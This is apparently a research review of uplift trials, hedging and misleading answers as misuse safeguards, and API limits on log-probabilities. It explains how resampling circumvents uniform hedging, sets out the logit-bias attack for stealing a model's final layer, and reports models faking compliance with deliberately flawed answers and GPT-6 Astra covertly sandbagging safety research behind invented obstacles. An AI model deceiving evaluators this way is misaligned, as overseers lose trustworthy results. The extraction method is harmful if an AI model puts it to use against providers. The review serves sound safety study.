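Humanity's Last Exam looks like an exception, where participants using models did better than the models alone, but the evidence is thin. The trial used only 18 questions with one participant each, and the researchers stopped it early because a few participants had found the questions posted online. Participants could also use Deep Research, while the researchers tested the models with a single plain prompt, so web search alone might explain the difference.

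### What a missing single-model arm leaves open

The treatment arm combined at least four advantages: having a model, asking it repeatedly, comparing it with others, and requesting research reports. The odds ratio measures their joint effect. The study's results are compatible with one good model producing nearly all of that effect, or with a large part of it coming from noticing when models disagreed.

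The researchers can't tell from the logs alone whether checking answers improved accuracy. The platform recorded nearly every query, so they could count how often someone asked two models the same question. But people tend to check the answers they doubt. If participants checked mainly the hard questions, the checked answers would be less accurate than the unchecked ones even if checking helped every time.

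The gap matters because several of the benchmarks are well suited to cross-checking. Three of them required selecting every correct statement from a list of four to ten. A list of six statements, at least one of them correct, has 63 possible answers, so two models that guess independently will seldom match. Models can still make the same mistake, but agreement should be a better sign of a correct answer here than on questions with four options.

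### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The other trial took place in a real laboratory. Its full results are more informative than the 5.2% and 6.6% completion rates. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, over 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. All received four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned to a group.

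The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring the amount of an RNA molecule. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as many times as they liked. Participants in the treatment arm could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and could run several at once. The researchers blocked other companies' models.

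The main measure was completing the three middle tasks, which only nine people did. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Over the whole trial, the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the single significant result is weaker evidence than a P value of 0.025 would normally be.

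The researchers combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. This is a ratio of success rates, unlike the 4.16 in the question-based study. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest decrease in success or a large increase. The treatment arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

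These participants could cross-check freely, but the trial provides little evidence of whether they did. OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%, but those totals could be the same if each participant had used only one company's models. Heavier use of models didn't clearly predict success at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). As with the logs of checked answers, this comparison is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

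The laboratory also gave participants some of the feedback that a confidence signal would otherwise have to provide. In the DNA task, they could send up to four samples of each product a day for sequencing and see the results within 24 hours. Models often gave them wrong sequences. The researchers could run the logged prompts 20 times each on several models to see whether disagreement between the answers would have flagged those errors. This would cost far less than another trial.

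### Access rules in developers' own trials

Earlier laboratory trials, including *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were much smaller, with ten or fewer participants according to Hong and colleagues. Developers have mostly tested planning on paper, with one model at a time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that OpenAI's 100-person trial of GPT-4 found at most a mild gain over using the internet, which wasn't statistically significant.

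By July 2025, Anthropic was running trials with 8 to 10 people per group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan, with either basic internet resources or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute's table lists no trials for the other six developers it covers, including OpenAI, so it evidently leaves out the older GPT-4 trial.

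Anthropic's 2026 trials were still small, and each participant used at most one model. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes trials in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise worked with or without the model. In one trial, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2* of the same notes. This comparison shows which model helped more, but not what someone would gain from using both.

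Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a chemistry trial in which seven people with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but groups this small can establish only very large effects. If all seven people with the model had succeeded at a task and only one of the other three had, a standard one-sided test would give P = 0.067, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A separate biology trial had five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models.

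| Trial | Comparison group | Models allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet only | Several, from at least three companies |
| Hong and colleagues | Internet only | Leading models from three companies |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Internet only | Claude without safeguards |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 chemistry | Internet only (three people) | One early version of Mythos 5, with search |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | No internet-only group described | One early version of Mythos 5.1, with search |

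The Mythos 5 testers came across a confidence signal that users can build when they found that the model gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions. Anthropic rightly counts this as a weakness of the model, but it also lets a user who asks twice see that the estimate is unreliable. The model presented figures with equal confidence whether it had found, interpolated or invented them, and the chemistry testers concluded that they could tell these apart only by working out each figure again. In the biology trial, all five teams made the same central choice, yet all their plans had critical gaps when scrutinized, so agreement between teams that use the same model is weak evidence that a plan would work.

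In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described an exercise that compared how specialists and generalists performed with the model. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical disease. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise didn't test this because every team had it. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations.

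A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to test that model alone, but the right comparison is with what people can already use, including competitors' models. Suppose novices score 5% with the internet, 16% with the models already on the market, and 18% with the new model added. A trial comparing the new model with the internet alone might show an uplift of ten percentage points or more, although releasing the model adds only two. That trial would also not measure any benefit of using the new model as a second opinion.

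### A trial with four arms

The design proposed below could isolate the value of cross-checking by changing one rule at a time. Model A should be the most accurate of the three models on practice questions, so that participants can't gain just by switching to a better model.

| Arm | What participants receive | What the step from the previous arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | One answer per question from Model A | (starting point) |
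| Free resampling | As many separate answers from Model A as they request | The value of asking again |
| Several models | As many answers as they request from Models A, B and C | The value of other models |
| Agreement display | The same models, plus a display that asks each one five times and shows how often each answer recurs | The value of automating the comparison |

In every arm, the models would return a complete written answer and take no follow-up questions. If the other arms allowed follow-up questions, participants in the one-answer arm would lose the chance to ask for explanations as well as the chance to resample. Excluding conversation makes the trial less realistic, and a later trial could restore it. Adding an internet-only arm would also measure ordinary uplift, but the four arms can show what cross-checking adds without it.

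The tasks should be harmless but resemble the hazardous ones in the ways that affect the confidence signal. Questions about keeping yeast cultures healthy, diagnosing a failed school chemistry experiment or repairing electronics would work, because novices can't easily judge the answers, a wrong answer wastes time, and experts can agree on an answer key. The set should mix calculations, lists of statements and four-option questions. It should also include questions on which the models repeat the same wrong answer, in the proportion that occurs naturally.

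For each question, participants would submit an answer, rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and decide whether to bet on being right. A correct bet could earn $1 and an incorrect one could cost $3, so betting would make money on average only if the chance of being right were above 75%. Betting resembles deciding whether to spend scarce materials on advice, and researchers could use the bets to calculate each person's coverage and selective accuracy.

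The software would log each request, the model that answered it, and whether the participant followed the most common answer. Researchers could then apply a fixed rule to the same samples, such as betting whenever at least 80% agree, and compare the result with what participants did. If participants in the display arm did worse than the rule, they must have overridden good advice or trusted bad majorities, and researchers could use the logs to tell which.

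If asking again and adding models made little difference but the display helped a lot, people seldom cross-check well on their own. Existing trials would then understate what a novice could do with a simple script. If none of these steps helped, user-built signals would matter less in practice than benchmark results suggest, at least for the people and tasks in the trial.

### How many people it would take

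The number of participants depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in selective accuracy from 80% to 85% between two arms. If all bets were independent, each arm would need about 900. But answers from one person resemble each other, which reduces what each adds:

Effective number of answers = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

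where N is the number of people, m is the number of bets each person makes, and r is the correlation between one person's results. With 20 bets each and a correlation of 0.05, 900 independent answers require about 88 people per arm. Correcting for the three planned comparisons raises this to about 118, or 470 people in total. A rise from 80% to 90% would need only about 26 per arm. Longer tests help less than more people, because doubling the bets per person to 40 adds only about a third to the effective number.

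A trial of this size is feasible online but barely feasible in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, given the rate they saw without models. An 80% chance would require roughly 310 people per arm, or more than 1,200 for four arms, with each person working for eight weeks. Even that many people might not be enough, because the differences between rules on model access would probably be smaller than a doubling. Researchers could instead test cross-checking online and use laboratory trials to find out whether better advice leads to more successful experiments.

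### Skill and information hazards

Participants need both knowledge of the subject and experience with language models, and existing trials often fail to distinguish the two. Some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had previously worked on evaluating or prompting models, so they may have been better at cross-checking than ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately used paired teams to supply experience with models. A four-arm trial should recruit people with and without each skill and spread them evenly across the arms. The display would probably help people inexperienced with models most, since it does the comparison for them, while subject knowledge should help when the models share a mistake. Testing these predictions would take several times as many people, because differences between groups are harder to detect than overall effects.

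The trial could create hazards through its tasks, what participants learn and the published results. Hong and colleagues limited the task hazards by using harmless cells, bacteria and viruses, and by ensuring that no task used the product of another, so nobody carried out a complete process. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The four-arm trial would need less protection because its questions are harmless and majority voting has been public since 2022.

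The researchers could publish the overall differences between arms but withhold the display's best settings and code, to avoid giving a malicious user a tested tool. Results from harmless questions may not fully apply to hazardous subjects, where models may refuse or repeat the same mistakes more often. A government institute could check this privately by sampling the models on both kinds of question, without showing the hazardous ones to any novice.

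## Whether hedging or hidden confidence reduces misuse

A developer might try to keep users from identifying a model's reliable answers on hazardous subjects by having the model state no confidence, or attach the same hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", to every answer. A user can get around both measures by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears. The measures therefore work mainly on people who don't resample, and experiments on how people react to hedges suggest a modest effect even on them.

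### Five interventions

Omitting confidence and hedging are the mildest of five things a developer could do. The table applies each to a harmless question.

| Intervention | Possible reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Effect on the words around the answer | Effect on the distribution of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting stated confidence | "Canberra." | Removes "90% sure" | None |
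| Hedging every answer equally | "I'm not sure, but it may be Canberra." | Adds the same phrase each time | Little or none, if training leaves the answers alone |
| Refusing | "I can't help with that." | Replaces the whole reply | Moves probability from answers to refusals |
| Removing the knowledge | "Melbourne." | None | Makes right answers rarer |
| Giving misleading answers | "Sydney." | None | Moves probability to wrong answers on purpose |

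Omitting a model's stated confidence deprives any user of little information, because the ratings cluster at the top of the scale and users can still measure agreement across samples. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that this agreement was the strongest of the existing signals they compared. Withholding log-probabilities hides more, but it involves changing the API rather than the model's replies.

Refusing hides the confidence signal only if the model refuses consistently. If it refuses a fraction r of the time, regardless of what it would have answered, each answer's share of all replies falls from p to (1 − r)p, so the answers keep the same proportions to one another. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works.

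### Why agreement survives a uniform hedge

If a developer adds "I'm not sure, but" to every reply on a subject, readers can't use the phrase to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also lose a clue if the model used to write "certainly" more often when it was right. But a user who asks for Australia's capital 20 times can ignore the phrase and count how often each city appears. If 16 of the replies name Canberra, the agreement rate is still 0.8.

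An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that give it, and adding a phrase to those texts doesn't change that sum. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* about any hedging rule that doesn't change the asserted content.

The result holds exactly if software adds the hedging phrase to finished replies. A model trained to write the hedge itself might also change its answers, so the argument covers that case only with evidence that the answers stay the same. It also depends on users resampling, and on agreement among the samples being informative for the subject in question.

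Ordinary users probably don't resample much. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which reviews earlier research, says that people rarely verify outputs systematically, especially under time pressure. Chat logs can't settle the matter because they record what users type next but not what users believe or decide afterwards, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

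People may check AI answers less than they report. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave participants medical questions with answers and links from a fictional AI search engine. Participants opened a link on about a third of the questions but said they had used the links on 64% to 72%. Some may have read only the links' titles.

For someone planning serious misuse, though, asking a question 20 times is little effort compared with weeks of laboratory work. It takes minutes, or seconds with a script. The assumption is weak for casual users but much stronger for the determined ones that safeguards are mainly meant to stop.

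How informative agreement is depends on the subject. In Ding's audit of GPT-4.1, it ranged from nearly useless to good. Where it is useless, hedging every answer equally leaves the user with no signal from that model. The hedging may not remove much, though, because people learn little from a model's wording anyway.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. They showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Each person judged 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model. The models' own confidence, computed from token probabilities that the participants never saw, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers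 chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, so these figures may not carry over to an ordinary mix of questions. They do suggest that hedging every answer equally would remove the weaker signal, which people get from the text, but leave the stronger one in the token probabilities.

### Whether training to hedge changes the answers

The best evidence comes from a method that hedges selectively. Eikema and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 5,654 trivia questions. For each response, they measured the share of the others that didn't contradict it and turned that share into a phrase, such as "likely" for 60% and "very likely" for 85%. They then trained three models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters on the hedged responses.

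To see whether the answers had moved, they took 20 responses per question from the 13-billion-parameter model before and after training, grouped them by meaning, and computed the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) and q(a) are answer a's shares before and after. No answer's share can change by more than this distance. If the TVD is 0.05, an answer with an 80% share before training still has between 75% and 85% afterwards.

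Two sets of samples from the same model also differ by chance. For a model that answers Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20%, two sets of 20 responses would differ by about 0.10 on average. Eikema and colleagues therefore compared the shift from training with the distance between two sets from the original model, and found the two were similar.

Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on three question sets. Prompting the original model to express uncertainty raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The grading may explain part of that rise, because it counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, and a hedging model may mention more than one answer.

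A uniform hedge should be easier to learn, because the model only has to add one phrase and doesn't have to judge when to use it. It would probably change the answers even less, but this study didn't test uniform hedging and covered only small models and short factual questions.

The position of the hedge could matter too, because a hedge can influence the answer only if it comes first. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found that when GPT-3 hedged, it gave more weight to alternative answers. This is probably because it hedged more on questions that were hard for it, but an opening "I'm not sure" might also make alternatives more probable. If that happened on every question, agreement rates would fall and a user with a fixed cut-off would accept fewer answers, but the ranking of answers by agreement could stay the same.

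### What people do with expressed doubt

The case for hedging is that many people ask once and act on the tone of the reply, rather than asking several times and counting how often each answer appears. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* describes how fluent, confident text leads users to overestimate its reliability, and how references raise trust even when they are fabricated.

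In a test with another 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied its length. Each step down in expressed certainty clearly lowered people's confidence in the answer. Longer explanations raised confidence without helping people separate right answers from wrong ones.

However, lower confidence didn't lead to better decisions. When participants had to answer multiple-choice questions themselves, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The researchers also simulated well-placed hedges by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and ranked the answers better, but their own answers were no more accurate because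 they had no better alternatives to the answers they doubted.

In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions and could look things up. The search engine was right on four of the questions. In two of the groups, it hedged on four of the eight, regardless of whether it was right. With first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", participants agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% without hedges. Their accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 63.9% without hedges and 74.2% for people who had no AI. Impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but it seems") had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant.

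The next table shows participants' accuracy, with the last two rows coming from the group that saw first-person hedges.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI that sometimes hedged, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| AI that sometimes hedged, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

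A hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those effects held for other systems, a hedge on every answer would help users when the AI's accuracy a satisfies

8.4 × (1 − a) > 3.0 × a

which means below about 74%. Above that, hedging would make users less accurate, because they would reject more right answers than wrong ones. This is a rough estimate, since the breakdown was exploratory and its margins of error are wide.

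Accuracy rose because participants did their own internet searches more often when answers were hedged (34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones). This is a problem for a safeguard, because a hedge that sends someone with bad intentions to a better source helps them. The benefit to them would probably be smaller, since reliable sources on hazardous subjects are harder to find than medical advice, but a safeguard's designers would not want any benefit.

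A hedge may also lose its effect when every answer has one. More than half of the participants who saw hedges (102 of 186) took them to mean that the system couldn't answer that particular question well. They would have no reason to think so if the system hedged on everything. A few participants already saw the hedges as a way to avoid liability, and hedging every answer would invite more people to dismiss them as boilerplate.

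Other experiments show that the effect of hedging depends heavily on placement and format. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers put hedges on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong, and people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the model placed the hedges itself, 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct turns. Acceptance dropped by 16 points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on correct turns, and neither change was significant. Poorly placed hedges seem to lower trust in correct and incorrect turns about equally, which is also what a uniform hedge would do at best.

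Marking uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them spot its errors. Showing uncertainty for relationships between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which had about 200 participants, explaining the system's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the system. Their confidence was only slightly lower when the system was less certain (5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9).

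All these experiments involved people with honest aims and harmless tasks. No published study appears to have tested hedging as a safeguard against misuse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) comes closest, but it only calls calibration dual-use and leaves defences against its adversarial use to future work. Researchers could fill this gap by adding a uniformly hedged version of Model A to the one-answer and free-resampling arms of the four-arm trial. If the argument about agreement is right, the hedge should change what people do more in the one-answer arm than in the free-resampling arm.

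### Misleading answers as a deterrent

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible wrong answers, a step beyond hedging, may deter misuse better than refusals. They add that such answers can raise the user's confidence, and present the idea as something they observed in their novice trial.

The study didn't test this, because it didn't assign participants to receive refusals or misleading answers. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, so refusals that stopped someone were probably rare. The study coded participants' notes for refusals but had no category for misleading answers. The refusal category is also doubtful, because it flagged 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without, who had no model that could refuse them.

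The idea is still plausible, given how often the novices were certain of wrong answers. To test it fairly, researchers could use harmless questions and randomly give participants either a refusal or a plausible wrong answer. They would then record how long participants spent, where they looked next and whether their final answer was right. It would also be important to vary whether participants had access to several models, because a false answer from one company's model may not match the others' answers.

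*HoneyTrap* (2026) proposes a defence that answers benign requests normally but responds to those it judges malicious with delays and misleading replies, so that attackers lose time and computing resources. This depends on telling the two kinds of request apart. If 100 requests in 100,000 were malicious, and the system caught 95 of them but misjudged 1% of the rest, it would mislead 95 malicious users and 999 honest ones. Honest users may act on a false answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere.

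### Models that already answer falsely

Some models give misleading answers without any such system around them. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) put harmful requests to more than 80 models and asked each to choose between complying, refusing and pretending to comply by giving a deliberately flawed answer. Many preferred to pretend, though GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models pretended more often. Across models, pretending had no reliable link with general ability, and models from the same company could differ sharply. The researchers found no clear cause. Where they could compare versions of a model, neither reasoning nor the type of post-training had a significant effect.

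The models were given pretence as an explicit option, with examples, so the shares show what models choose when offered that option, not how often a chatbot pretends unprompted.

When the researchers instructed models to produce such fakes, stronger models produced more convincing ones. The fakes fooled every automated grader the researchers tried, including two designed to judge accuracy as well as compliance. An evaluator who tests safeguards by counting successful attacks will therefore count a fake as a success, and the model will look less safe than it is.

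Tests of dangerous knowledge could instead underestimate what a model knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 out of 100 questions but deliberately answers 20 of those wrongly, so it scores 50%. If it had refused those 20, an evaluator could have counted refusals as successes and reported an upper limit of 70%. Deliberate mistakes look like ignorance, so the usual ways of counting refusals don't correct for them. Majority votes and pass@k don't help either if the model gives false answers every time.

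The same behaviour can obstruct an attacker. In a small test with one open-weight model told to pretend, an automated attack appeared to succeed, but the researchers classed 96% of the harmful-looking outputs as fakes. An attacker would have to optimise for useful answers instead of compliance, and usefulness is harder to measure. The paper nonetheless advises developers not to encourage the behaviour, because it may only delay attackers and could spread to subjects where nobody wants it. It also notes that current models may be better at writing harmful instructions than at falsifying them, so a supposed fake could contain correct information.

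### Removing the knowledge instead

Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data, so the model has less to reveal however often a user asks. How well this works probably depends on the subject. Filtering might be more effective in subjects that depend on specialised facts than in hacking, which draws heavily on general programming skill that developers want to keep.

A filtered model can still be far more capable than the one it replaces. If an old model scores 30% on a hacking test, and its successor would score 90% without filtering and 80% with it, filtering doubles the successor's failure rate but removes only a sixth of its gain over the old model.

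Removing knowledge affects a user-built confidence signal differently from hedging. Suppose filtering changes a model's answers from 80% Canberra to 30% Canberra, 30% Sydney, 25% Melbourne and 15% Perth. The majority vote no longer reliably picks Canberra, but the low agreement correctly indicates that the model lacks the knowledge. The user still has a working signal but fewer answers worth trusting. If filtering instead left the model with a popular misconception, it might answer Sydney 80% of the time, and the high agreement would mislead the user. How much harm filtering prevents depends on which of these happens, and a drop in average score doesn't distinguish them.

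Filtering also disadvantages honest users, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as people who attack them. But it doesn't require the model to misrepresent its knowledge, and it doesn't depend on recognising who is asking.

### The cost to honest users and to honesty

Uniform hedging would hurt honest users more than determined attackers. Someone with an ordinary biology question usually reads one reply, so its wording is the only warning they get. The experiment with exactly targeted hedges showed that well-placed hedges can make this warning useful, but hedging every answer equally removes that benefit. An attacker with a script can recover much of the lost information by asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers, wherever agreement between them helps predict whether they are correct.

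Hedges that match the model's real uncertainty have the opposite problem, because they reveal the agreement rate to everyone in a single reply. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) goes a step beyond Eikema and colleagues' method by converting the agreement rate into the corresponding accuracy on questions with known answers, then training GPT-4.1-mini to state that figure. A model trained this way spares both honest and malicious users the need to resample.

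A developer could have a system express its actual confidence on ordinary subjects but give the same hedge on all hazardous ones, however confident it is. The system would then have to detect hazardous questions, which it must also do to refuse them. Refusing withholds the answer as well as the confidence, so the uniform hedge would be useful mainly in borderline cases where refusing would turn away too many honest users.

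Hedging everything also conflicts with honesty as a design goal. "I'm not sure" is false if the model would give the same answer 99 times out of 100 and has good grounds for it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its models to be very helpful while remaining honest and avoiding deception. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes the guidance that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't helping, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for not helping.

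A model meets that standard if it refuses openly, but not if it gives false answers. It can also meet the standard while omitting its confidence, if it says plainly that it doesn't give confidence ratings on the subject. Saying this would hide as much as a uniform hedge does, without misstating the model's certainty.

According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covertly held back when people used it for AI safety research, citing invented obstacles or leaving work undone without saying so. It completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in scenarios about safety testing, compared with 16% in scenarios about testing basic capabilities. OpenAI's engineers suspect that safety training had accidentally rewarded covert avoidance, and the company found a grading tool that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage, but researchers could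 still have relied on incomplete results without realising the model had held back.

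## What API restrictions remove and what they leave

Most confidence signals reach users through an API, the interface that lets other programs query a model. A developer can restrict the data that the API returns with each answer without changing the answer itself. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic returned no token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, and Google had stopped returning them for Gemini 3. These restrictions remove the signals that users can read from a single response. Users can still measure the agreement rate by sending the same question repeatedly, and twenty answers from Claude Fable 5.2 cost less than two dollars.

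### What the providers return

| Models | Token probabilities | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Allowed with reasoning off | November 2026 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 alternatives per token | July 2025 launch |
| Google Gemini 3 series | None | August 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude | None, and never offered | June 2026 |
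| xAI, all available models | Returned | December 2025 |
| DeepSeek, and Kimi and GLM models hosted by Cloudflare | Up to 20 alternatives, with possible exceptions for DeepSeek's reasoning models | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models on the user's own computer | All | Permanent |

In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to drop log-probabilities, temperature and top_p (a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens) from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so their users have lost all three. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

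The smaller GPT-6 models can run without reasoning, but log-probabilities may not work even when they are permitted. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives caused a server error. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but none from GPT-5.4 mini. These failures look like faults rather than policy, since OpenAI has separate error messages for requests it doesn't allow.

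Google's change was more abrupt. Dong announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, in July 2025. In 2026 a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to two Gemini 3 models had worked until that day and now failed. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked Google in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether the omission was a bug or deliberate. The reply, which didn't mention Gemini 4, was that the API was working as intended and no longer returned log-probabilities for the 3.X models.

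Anthropic had less to withdraw because it has never exposed log-probabilities, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers software written for OpenAI's API, lists requests for them as "ignored". The company once let users set the temperature. Since Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date to April 16, 2026, changing temperature, top_p or top_k (another limit on the draw) from its default has caused an error. The same rule came with Claude Sonnet 5 in June. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also return only summaries of their reasoning, so users can't compare the full chains behind two answers.

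### The attack behind the earlier limits

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary API users could recover a model's final layer, which gave providers a reason to restrict these outputs.

In that layer, the model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

logits = W · g(prompt)

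Here g(prompt) is the list of internal numbers, and h is much smaller than the vocabulary. Llama 7B, for example, has an h of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. However many prompts someone tries, the lists of logits can vary in only h independent ways. If h were 2, every list would be a mixture of the same two lists. An attacker can therefore find h by collecting lists until every new one is a mixture of the old ones. A singular value decomposition of the collected lists gives h and also recovers W, except for an unknown h-by-h transformation.

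The APIs returned only the top few log-probabilities, not the full list of logits. But they also had a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit and which developers use to steer what a model writes. An attacker could add a large bias B to an unlikely token i, lifting it into the top five, and compare its log-probability y_i with that of the usual top token R:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

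where z stands for the original logits. In the Canberra question, option B had a logit of 3 and option D, Perth, had a logit of 0. A bias of 10 raises Perth to 10, so Canberra's log-probability is now 7 lower than Perth's. Adding the bias back gives −7 + 10 = 3, the original gap. With five log-probabilities per response, each query reveals four such gaps, and the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

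Recovering the final layer cost Carlini and colleagues $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. Finding just the hidden dimension, h, for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and they estimated that recovering the full final layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted what they recovered. They saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer, so the attack was far from copying a whole model.

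The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. By their account, Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited requests that used logit bias and log-probabilities together, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic was never vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias. Removing log-probabilities alone wouldn't have stopped the attack, though the best version without them needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the version that used them.

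This explains the 2024 limits better than it explains the later removals. The fix targeted a combination of two settings and left log-probabilities available on their own. Google launched log-probabilities for Gemini more than a year after its fix, so it evidently considered them acceptable by then.

### The reasons given for the later removals

In these guides and replies, none of the three companies links the later removals to misuse or model stealing. The error message that developers quote from OpenAI says only that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. The reply about Gemini gives no reason. In its migration guide, Anthropic recommends steering models through prompts instead of sampling settings, and adds that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

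Other explanations are plausible but are guesses. The final-answer probabilities of reasoning models are a poor guide to whether an answer is right, so a company might drop them to avoid misleading its customers. Companies also want to stop competitors from copying their models. Anthropic blocks some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning under terms that restrict reverse engineering and duplicating its outputs, though it doesn't connect this to log-probabilities. The reason for removing sampling settings may be technical. According to the release notes, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack Anthropic's watermark, which identifies AI-written text, if the request changes the temperature. Anthropic doesn't give that as its reason for removing the setting from newer models.

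### What repeated answers cost

Someone without log-probabilities has to pay for more answers. The cost of K answers is

Cost = K × (output tokens × output price + input tokens × input price)

Since November 9, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic bills hidden reasoning as output. Twenty answers of 2,000 tokens each, including reasoning, cost $1.60, and sending a 500-token question each time adds $0.08. If the model uses 20,000 reasoning tokens per answer, twenty answers cost about $16.

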